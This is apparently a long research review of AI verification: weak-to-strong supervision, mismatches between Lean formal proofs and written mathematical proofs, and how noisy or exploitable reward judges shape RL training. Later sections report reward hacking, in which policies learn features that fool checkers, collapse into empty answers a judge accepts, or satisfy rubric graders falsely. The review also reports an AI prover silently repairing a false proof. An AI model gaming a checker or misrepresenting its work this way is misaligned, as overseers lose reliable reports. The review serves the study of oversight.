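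In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method failed in production, and Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' "most effective". But Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top ideas, and the one they name had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better. They think the gain was so small because Sonnet 4 had only weak preferences between the two answers when made to answer with a single letter. They suspect that letting the model reason before choosing might help, but they haven't tried it.

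The student never trained on a true label in the legitimate runs. But the agents chose its training method using a score calculated from true labels, and a developer would have no such score when no expert can judge the output.

### Filtering labels and choosing supervisors

A developer can try to remove wrong labels before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether each of a supervisor's labels was correct, using the supervisor's internal activations, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. In one of their tests, the supervisor scored 52.6% on multiple-choice questions. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 87.1% after training on the filtered labels and 87.0% after training on true labels.

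Filtering contributed less to this than one might assume from the supervisor's low score. The same student scored 79.4% before any of this training and 86.0% after training on unfiltered weak labels. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78, so a high PGR can partly reflect what the student could do beforehand. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. Across eight pairs of supervisor and student, filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from true labels in five, better in one and worse in two. The filter needs some questions with true answers to learn from, and it works less well when the format changes, such as from multiple choice to chess puzzles.

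Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead trained the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. They used the student's own label when it was confident that it could, and otherwise used the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The supervisor was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the student had 14 billion parameters.

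| Task | Supervisor | Student on all weak labels | Student with selected labels | Trained on true labels | PGR, all weak labels | PGR, selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Commonsense reading questions | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.35 |

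Selection helped on all three tasks, but most of the gap remained on two of them. The confidence loss from the OpenAI study had a negative PGR on the yes-or-no questions, so a method that helps on one task can hurt on another. Lang and colleagues also needed questions with known correct answers to teach the student to recognize when it was right.

Experts are less reliable outside their specialities, which is where many frontier questions fall. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied a similar problem with images. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs, then had it label degraded ones to train a student model. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of degradation. Their remedy trains the student first on examples where several supervisors agree, then adjusts each supervisor's weight as training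 continues. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the highest weight, although the method had no true labels to identify it. The remedy would probably work less well if the supervisors made the same mistakes, as the nine model judges in Kohli's study often did, because the student would start by learning the wrong answers they agreed on.

Li and Cai show that no method can always choose the right supervisor from unlabelled data. They construct two situations with the same questions and the same labels from every supervisor, but different true answers. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other, and a developer who sees only the labels can't tell which situation applies. A limited number of true labels can show which one does. The number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors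 remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. A developer choosing among a few experts might therefore need only a modest set of questions with known answers, as long as those questions resemble the ones nobody can answer.

### From questions with answers to questions without

Experts who can't judge a research-level proof can usually judge an easier one. A developer could train a model only on questions that experts can answer reliably and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. This avoids wrong labels, but the model has to extrapolate.

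Burns and colleagues tested whether models trained on easy problems improve on harder ones, using chess puzzles rated by how hard people find them. They trained models on the correct moves for easy puzzles, with a maximum rating set between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on the average puzzle and often on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as they had without this training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples generally helped. Current models may extrapolate further, but the chess result shows that improvement on moderately harder questions doesn't guarantee improvement on the hardest.

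The jump is larger when the hard task is of a different kind and has no checkable answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They call the checkable task the training proxy and the other the true task. Success depends on three conditions:

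- Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
- That relationship still holds when the model moves from training to real use.
- The model's performance also holds up when it moves to real use.

They are less worried about the move to real use, because developers can keep training on data from it. The harder problem is showing that the proxy and the true task are related closely enough, since measuring this directly requires someone to judge the true task. They suggest either developing a theory of generalisation that can predict when skills transfer, or finding better ways to judge the true task, such as debate. If developers need better judges, though, they still need the kind of verifier that weak-to-strong generalisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

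A common reply is that skills already transfer from tasks with answer keys to tasks without them, since models trained increasingly on mathematics and code are also good at writing. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers have had a useful training signal for it. The models' writing ability is therefore weak evidence that skills transfer to tasks that people judge badly.

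Researchers can approximate the hard case with tasks whose answers can be checked. They could train a model on non-experts' labels and score it against experts' answers, or test it on research problems that people solved after its training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues propose both kinds of task. The results would show how far a model can surpass a weak human supervisor, which is closer to the real problem than surpassing a small model. Applying those results to tasks beyond the best experts would still be an extrapolation.

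### Learning the expert's opinion instead of the truth

The most worrying possibility, as in the example of 1,000 proofs, is that the student learns to predict what the experts would say. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's view, so that copying the supervisor required no skill. The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 respectively on the original tasks.

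A frontier model trained on human labels may be closer to this situation than the students in the main experiments were. Those students' pretraining data contained little or no output from the small models that supervised them, but a great deal of human writing. A model trained on mathematicians' papers, reviews and forum posts can probably predict many of their verdicts. Burns and colleagues therefore caution that their results may be too optimistic, and the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes may not hold when the supervisors are human.

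Experts also make different kinds of mistakes than small models do. The wrong key in the physics exam, −√2 instead of 2 − √2, looks like an isolated slip, and a student that knows the physics could ignore a few of those. Linus Pauling's rejection of Shechtman's diffraction pattern, by contrast, followed a rule that most crystallographers accepted and that a student could easily learn. On questions at the limit of human knowledge, such shared assumptions are likely to do more damage than slips. When Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with the same accuracy but different patterns of mistakes, PGR varied widely between them.

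Even a student that ignores the experts' mistakes may not know the correct answers. Many of the tasks in the OpenAI study resembled material that the students had already read, written by people who knew the answers, but no such material exists for tasks beyond human ability. An image experiment in the same study partly addresses this problem. The student had learned from pictures without any labels, and its supervisor, a much older network called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. It therefore outperformed its supervisor on categories that nobody had taught it in advance. However, recognising objects is a very different task from judging new mathematics.

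Supporters of the approach also hope to distinguish truth from opinion without labels. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for verdicts that are consistent with one another, come naturally to the model, and differ from the supervisor's when the supervisor is wrong. The swapped-answer method in the Anthropic study uses consistency in this way and can correct a student whose verdict depends on the order of the answers. But a student that predicts a consistent expert's opinions would pass the same check.

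Corrected answer keys would allow a more direct test. A developer could train a student on the original keys from exams such as Humanity's Last Exam and then ask it new questions on which experts tend to make the same mistakes. If the student answered correctly without having seen the corrections during training, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than the experts' opinions. However, the test would cover only mistakes that experts have since discovered, and a student might correct those while still copying the ones nobody has noticed.

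## Whether a passed proof check certifies what was claimed

Lean's kernel has no opinions to copy, so it can't inherit the shared assumptions that mislead experts and the models trained on their labels. But people often want more from a checked proof than the kernel checks. When a company announces that Lean has verified its result, readers may take that to mean any of four things:

- The formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean, is true.
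- The formal statement means the same as the theorem that the company announced.
- The written proof, the paper that people read, is correct.
- The result matters.

The kernel settles only whether the formal statement is true. It never reads the paper or the announcement.

A file that compiles does not guarantee that even the formal statement is true. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, had Lean list the axioms behind every compiled proof from three AI provers. On a set of university competition problems, 19 of the 44 proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B compiled at the largest budget depended on a "sorry" placeholder. A scan for that word had missed them because a bug in one tactic could leave the placeholder in the proof without the word. The other two provers had no such proofs. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the list of axioms exposed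 all 19 cases, so this kind of failure is easy to catch if somebody runs the check.

### A false proof that becomes a true one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with school algebra how a correct Lean proof can come from a wrong written one. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof claims that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

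and that both factors are nonnegative on that range. The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. At x = 0 the claimed product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square can't be negative and x + 1 can't be negative when x ≥ −1.

They gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Such a proof can be very short:

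```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line states the factorisation, and the `ring` tactic proves it by expanding both sides. A faithful translation would have put (x − 1)(x + 1)² on that line. That expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, so Lean would have rejected it and the user would have found the mistake. But the model repaired the proof, so a user who looked only at the verdict would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

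Translating a correct written proof into Lean can also produce a different proof. In another of their examples, the written proof rewrites a symmetric matrix in a more convenient basis before adding up squares. ChatGPT's Lean version skipped the change of basis and got the squares directly from the symmetry. Both proofs are valid, but Lean didn't check the written one.

### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

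Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code released alongside it. One mismatch concerns an operation, written N⁻¹, that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction for functions on a doubly periodic surface. The proof needs to bound the result's first m derivatives by derivatives of the original function F:

- In the paper, the bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F.
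- In Lean, it uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from how each argument adds up an infinite series. The paper splits F into waves with frequencies k. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives make the size of each wave shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing the differentiation multiplies this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves terms of about 1/|k|³. Their sum is finite in two dimensions because the exponent 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof instead uses a general lemma that leaves terms of about 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F.

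The Lean bound is weaker because it requires stronger assumptions about F. It was evidently strong enough for the rest of the Lean proof, which compiles. The arithmetic in the paper also works, so the mismatch isn't evidence of an error. But Lean didn't verify the paper's bound, so a mathematician who cites that bound can't rely on the Lean check.

The other mismatch is more fundamental and concerns a bound on pressure. To show that a certain solution is unique, the paper takes two candidates and proves that the difference between their velocities, w, must be zero. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region of radius R. The paper's bound depends on R and on a measure of the size of w. The Lean version's bound also depends on how steeply w varies, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

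The proofs of these bounds differ too. The paper cites a standard theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by moving to a setting where the fact it needs is easy to prove, though this requires an extra derivative. It probably does so because the easier fact took less work to formalise. The Lean version is slightly stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

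GPT-6 Astra also identified both mismatches in just over three minutes each, although the questions specified which passages to examine. Bastounis and colleagues say that checking such cases by hand is delicate and takes a lot of time. They expect to find more mismatches, including in OpenAI's companion proof about fluids without viscosity, but they haven't examined that proof closely.

### Why rewarding compilation encourages silent repairs

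A typical system for translating a proof into Lean starts with a formal statement and a written argument. It drafts a Lean proof using the written argument as a guide, compiles it, and revises it to fix any errors until Lean accepts it as a proof of the formal statement. No step compares the accepted proof with the written argument.

If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation into Lean cannot compile, so the system can pass the check only by departing from the argument. Training on that check makes such departures more likely, because the system gets a reward of 1 for repairing a false step and 0 for translating it accurately. Even when the written argument is correct, any valid proof gets the same reward, so training favours whichever proof the system can most easily get through Lean.

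A passed check may reveal little about whether the written proof is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that all the theorems in a batch are true, half of the written proofs are correct, and the system reaches a compiling proof for 95% of the correct ones and, by repairing them, for 80% of the wrong ones. By the formula for accepted outputs, only 54% of the written proofs that pass are correct, compared with 50% before the check. Lean's false positive rate is still close to zero as a verifier of the formal statement, but it is 80% as a verifier of the written proof, and that second rate rises as provers get better at repairs. If a prover could prove every theorem without help, every written proof would pass, and the check would not help distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones.

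Translating the finished Lean proof back into English doesn't fully solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to check that the new text matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original. A mathematician who only wants some correct written proof could use the new text without comparing it with the original, but somebody would still have to check it against the code.

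### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Bastounis and colleagues claim that faithful translation is even harder. Their argument uses a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For the polynomial numbered e, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which an equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and includes the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

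The identity is trivial, but r may not exist. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore gets n = 0 and r = 1, and the identity compiles even though r does not exist under the textbook's definition.

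Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can always decide whether n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. Showing that one particular n has no solution means ruling out infinitely many candidates, which is already as hard as the halting problem. Showing that no such n exists means settling this question for infinitely many values of n. They get harder problems without limit by nesting more conditions of the form "for every" and "there exists". This is what they mean when they call faithful translation harder than "any computational problem".

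The result applies to a translator that handles every possible text and always returns either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes returns "I don't know". The same limit applies to human translators, unless people can solve problems that no algorithm can.

A translator can also get around the example by writing, "There is a smallest n with this property, and the identity holds for r = 1/(n + 1)." That is a meaningful Lean statement whether or not n exists, and it is false if n doesn't exist. The translator doesn't have to decide whether n exists, because the difficulty is now in proving the statement. Compilers similarly translate programs without deciding whether they will halt.

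So the theorem rules out a perfect, fully general translator, but it doesn't predict how often a system will misstate ordinary mathematics. Similarly, AI provers are useful even though no algorithm can decide every mathematical question. The example is more useful as a warning that default values can let a flawed statement compile without any sign of a problem.

### What the critics concede

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, and they say they are not claiming that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But they note that a written proof and its Lean version can both be correct and still be completely different. Lean has verified only the version in the code, so they want the paper to be peer reviewed like any other proof. One valid proof is enough to know that the theorem is true, but a reader who wants to learn the method or reuse a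 lemma from the paper also needs the written proof to be correct.

All this assumes that the formal theorem matches the announced one. The usual defence is that people can check this because the statement is so much shorter than the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira make this argument and add that rechecking a random sample of such comparisons would show how often people and agents get them wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is an ideal case. Guu (2026) points out in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that the theorem's statement involves only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, so a reader can inspect it quickly, however long the proof is.

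### How often formal statements are wrong

Benchmarks offer the best evidence on faulty statements, because each one contains hundreds or thousands of problems translated into Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and the researchers count 398 of these as mechanically proven. Proven faults include supposed theorems that have counterexamples and conditions that nothing can satisfy.

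Most of the findings in the larger number are warnings, not proven faults. A warning might say, for example, that a statement divides by something without ruling out zero (in Lean, 2/0 is 0), and many turn out to be harmless. The total also counts the same problems again when they appear in different versions of a benchmark. Of the 398 proven faults, 199 are uses of axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and the other 199 come to about two for every hundred problems. The true error rate may be higher, because these checks can't detect a statement that is sensible and provable but different from the original.

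Some of the errors are easy to overlook:

- A problem from a linear algebra textbook lost the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs.
- A combinatorics problem required that a sequence have no shorter period than N, but its definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence. No sequence could satisfy the condition, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.
- In a number theory problem, the original text had two variables the wrong way round. The Lean version copied the mistake and also left out the definition of one of them.

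Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a case from real research, in which Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by proving a formal version weaker than the problem Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. A suspiciously easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

Faulty statements distort benchmark scores in both directions. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems by hand, one prover solved 3 of them and another solved 2, where neither had solved any before. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates. In training, an unprovable statement mostly wastes attempts, but a statement with impossible conditions does more harm if the policy learns to look for contradictions instead of proving theorems.

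Automated proof pipelines make similar errors. Gupta and Joshi report that one of them, which translates an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it, has a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Most of these errors probably arise in translation, since Lean rarely accepts a false statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a swarm of research agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut hidden in a definition. Listing the axioms wouldn't reveal this, because the proofs are valid but the definitions have changed what they prove.

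Translating whole books is harder still. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who examined one book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and who couldn't find a single accurate translation. Another reader found that in algebraic geometry the project had proved exactly what Mathlib already contained. These are forum comments on parts of the library, not a full audit, but Meta's own checks of meaning, done mainly with other AI systems, evidently missed errors that specialists found quickly.

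These rates don't apply directly to a famous theorem, because developers often produce benchmark statements in bulk, while many experts had read Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had a proof. The rates apply better to large releases such as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, since few people will study each formal statement.

### When a short statement has long definitions

A short statement can also take a long time to understand. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, formalised how an equation for a large cloud of particles follows from the motion of the individual particles. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that one statement in the project held only trivially, because it referred to a class of "test" functions that contained nothing but the zero function. Mathematicians often define a solution by requiring an equation to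 balance when multiplied by every test function. If the only test function is zero, the requirement becomes 0 = 0, and anything satisfies it. Lean accepted the statement. A human reviewer caught the problem by reading carefully, but had to examine the definition of the class as well as the theorem.

Moonshine is a much larger example. It connects the j-function, which comes from the study of elliptic curves, with the Monster, the largest of the exceptional finite symmetry groups known as sporadic groups. An early clue was the equation 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, in which the first number comes from the j-function and the second from the Monster. The theorem that Guu formalised takes three lines:

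```
theorem moonshineConjecture :
  ∃ e : VOA.Aut Vnat ≃* MonsterGroup,
    char Vnat = fun τ => VOA.jInvariant τ - 744
```

The theorem states that an algebraic object called `Vnat` has the Monster as its symmetry group, and that a function describing its size is the j-function minus 744. A reader must confirm that `Vnat`, `MonsterGroup`, `jInvariant` and `Aut` mean what their names suggest, but their definitions are in two large repositories, with too many dependencies to inspect quickly. Guu illustrates the risk with a toy example. If a library defined `IsPrime` to mean "prime and greater than 3", Lean would correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who trusted the name would conclude that this also holds for 2 and 3.

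The two repositories also described one of the central objects differently and used incompatible versions of Lean and Mathlib. Guu's project had to update one repository and then prove that the two descriptions agree. Every later update can change a definition, so someone has to keep checking that the theorem still means what was intended. Guu concludes that users will have to trust maintainers to do this, much as mathematicians already trust specialists.

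The name of a formalised conjecture can lead readers to think Lean has proved more than it has. One of the repositories also has its own version of the Conway–Norton conjecture, which assigns a particular group to each class of elements in the Monster. The Lean theorem proves that suitable groups exist, but not that they are the ones Conway and Norton specified. Guu reports this limit, but somebody who knew only that the conjecture "has been formalised" would probably miss it.

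The defence that people can read the statement is convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis. It is much less convincing for Moonshine, and for the Yang–Mills result, where expert readers found the first formal theorem too weak.

### What would settle the question

One way to check a formal statement is to have a second team write it again from the informal theorem, without seeing the first Lean version, and then use Lean to compare the two. This helps less if the teams share a source of error, such as the same model or a flawed definition from a common library.

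The teams should prove that their definitions describe the same objects. Proving that their statements imply each other is not enough, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator who changes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" to "there are infinitely many primes". Both are theorems, so Lean can easily prove that each implies the other. A proof that the definitions match would fail, since 9 is odd but not prime.

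Authors can also test definitions on cases where everyone knows the answer. Trying to prove that 2 satisfies `IsPrime`, or that a class of test functions contains a nonzero function, would have exposed two of the errors above. Such tests take little effort, and the Yang–Mills committee used similar ones.

Checking the written proof requires links between the text and the code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point to ProofFlow, a 2026 method that maps how the steps of a proof depend on each other and tries to preserve that structure in translation. A strict version of this idea could work as follows:

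1. Before proving anything, the translator writes a Lean statement for every lemma in the paper, with the same conditions and bounds.
2. A person or a separate model compares each Lean statement with the text.
3. The prover has to prove those exact statements, and may use only the earlier results that the paper cites for each one.
4. If it can't prove a lemma, it reports the failure to the author and leaves the lemma unchanged.

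Under these rules, the false factorisation would fail immediately, and the Navier–Stokes code would have to prove the bound with m + 4 derivatives. The prover could still use a different argument within a lemma, but each departure would be small enough for a reader to find.

This makes comparing statements the weak point. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in 92 formal problems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its objections were correct. Newer models may do better. Even at that rate, a model could make a useful first pass before human review, because a false alarm takes up only some of a reviewer's time. Its verdicts alone would make a poor reward, because a policy trained on them would lose reward for many faithful translations and could learn to write the kinds of mistranslation that the checking model misses.

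## Whether errors in the reward limit what training can correct

A grader that misses certain mistranslations gives an inaccurate reward, as does nearly every other verifier discussed so far. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in training. Some argue that errors only slow training down, and that as long as the judge accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, the policy will keep improving until it performs as well as it would have with a perfect reward. Others argue that the policy stops improving once the judge can no longer tell better outputs from worse ones, so a policy trained on an expert-level reward would keep the mistakes that experts don't notice. The first view is fairly accurate for random errors but much less so for errors that the policy can learn to trigger, and experts judging frontier work probably make many of those.

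### How a noisy judge steers a policy

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for "only slower" precise. It follows a policy's answers to a single question. Here p is the share of answers that are wrong (in the formula for accepted outputs, it was the share that are correct). The paper describes the judge by *Youden's index*, J = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

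1. The average reward is q = TPR·(1 − p) + FPR·p, which equals TPR − J·p. Each reward is 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. The training step subtracts the average from each reward and divides by σ. A correct answer then scores (TPR − q)/σ on average and a wrong one (FPR − q)/σ, so the gap between them is J/σ.
3. The policy holds its tendency to answer wrongly as a number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Averaged over all answers, the step changes z in proportion to −p(1 − p)·J/σ.
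4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Multiplying these together, with η for the size of the training step, gives

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over, and more training makes the policy worse.

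A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has J = 0.6. If 50 of 100 attempts are correct, the judge accepts 45 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Correct attempts earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so training favours the correct ones. The share of wrong answers falls at a rate of 0.077η, compared with 0.125η under a perfect judge.

The same judge would be very unreliable for deciding which results to accept. If one attempt in a hundred were correct, only 3% of the attempts it accepted would be correct. But in this model a positive J is enough for training, and J is positive exactly when passing makes an answer more likely to be correct, however slightly.

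Suppose, as an illustration, that the judge moves to frontier material, where its TPR is 0.5 and its FPR is 0.6, so J is −0.1. Out of the same 100 attempts, it accepts 25 correct ones and 30 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers rises slowly, at 0.013η, but it keeps rising with every further step.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python exercises. They randomly flipped a test suite's verdicts to set the error rate, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

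| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. Part of the fall in the last row may be due to the length limit. Answers that exceeded it scored 0 even if they were heading for the right result, which would have lowered J further. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy settings still behind, so they don't show that a noisy reward eventually catches up with a perfect one.

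The equation explains why the two settings with J = 0.3 did not do equally well. When 87% of attempts are wrong, σ is 0.19 for the judge whose only errors are false rejections and 0.44 for the judge whose only errors are false acceptances, so the first trains the policy about 2.3 times as fast.

### Random errors

Larger models have tolerated a lot of random noise in the reward. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% without flipped rewards. The low starting score suggests that some of the gain came from learning to present answers properly.

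Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped. J was 0.4, so the equation predicts only slower learning. The noise may not be the only cause, because this model seems to be fragile in training. When Plesner and colleagues trained it on programming tasks with error-free rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

How the errors are distributed also matters. Plesner and colleagues sometimes inverted the rewards of a whole group of attempts at the same question. Inverting a share f of groups makes the average training signal (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so it points in the right direction until f reaches one half. With Qwen3 8B, inverting up to 20% of groups reduced performance by less than one percentage point, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual attempts reduced it by about four points,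 probably because this scrambles the ranking within a group.

These experiments drew new errors each time a question came up, whereas an expert with a mistaken belief makes the same mistake every time.

### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted consistent errors in an accurate checker for adding and subtracting decimal numbers. Before this training, two models, sampled with the same settings as in training, got 21% and 16% of the problems right on the first attempt. After 500 training steps, their scores were as follows.

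| Errors planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a feature typical of correct work | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a feature typical of wrong work | 0.6% | 2.0% |

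Consistent false rejections did little harm, because the policy learned to present its answers in a form that passed. Consistent false acceptances either stopped progress early or destroyed the skill. The same pattern appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds.

The simple equation doesn't allow for this collapse. The faulty checker still accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and J could never fall below 0.

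In a hypothetical example, 90 of 100 attempts use the ordinary method, which is right 20% of the time, and 10 use a method that is always wrong but always accepted. The checker accepts all 18 correct answers and 10 of the 82 wrong ones, so J is 0.88. But the ordinary method receives an average reward of 0.2 and the bad method receives 1, so training moves the policy towards the bad method until no answers are correct. The equation assumes that training can directly change how often the policy is right. In practice, training more easily changes how often the policy uses each method, and it favours whichever method receives more reward.

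Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends largely on how often the policy shows the rewarded feature before training and whether answers with that feature are truly better or worse than average. A frequent feature that goes with bad answers leads to collapse. If a frequent feature goes with good answers, training reaches a plateau, where nearly everything passes and the rewards no longer distinguish between answers. A rare feature that goes with bad answers tends to disappear before it does any damage.

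A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. When the researchers made the checker accept near misses only on one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the policy ended up worse, presumably because it had learned to aim for that side.

Using an accurate verifier at every tenth step mostly rescued the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. With 256 outputs per step, that means 12,800 and 64,000 accurate verdicts respectively. A computer can supply that many for arithmetic, but a panel of experts couldn't for research proofs.

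### Judges that models learned to satisfy

Plesner and colleagues studied the errors a judge makes on its own, rather than planted ones, by replacing their test suite with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the smaller one accepted were more likely to be wrong. The smaller judge's result looks like reward hacking, though the researchers ran the experiment only once with each judge and did not identify a weakness that the policy had exploited.

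Gupta and Joshi's survey includes clearer cases. In one study, five of ten training runs against a model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Training the judges further on such cases prevented those collapses, but a new search found inputs that still fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. In another study, a weak judge graded answers against medical rubrics. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

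*Odds Law* (2026) proposes a stricter test than J for this situation, comparing the judge's TPR with the highest acceptance rate that any set of wrong outputs could achieve instead of the average rate. The highest rate is the right one to use for a policy that searches without limit, but almost no judge would pass, because a single wrong answer that it always accepts is enough to fail. Real policies search only the outputs they are reasonably likely to produce. For instance, in one of the surveyed studies, Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to learn to cheat, even after training on examples that included cheating.

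### Why frontier outputs are the difficult case

Wrong answers get harder to reject as generators improve. In *Variation in Verification*, the share of wrong answers that one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Assuming its true positive rate (TPR) was 0.95 in both cases, J (TPR − FPR) fell from 0.63 to 0.12.

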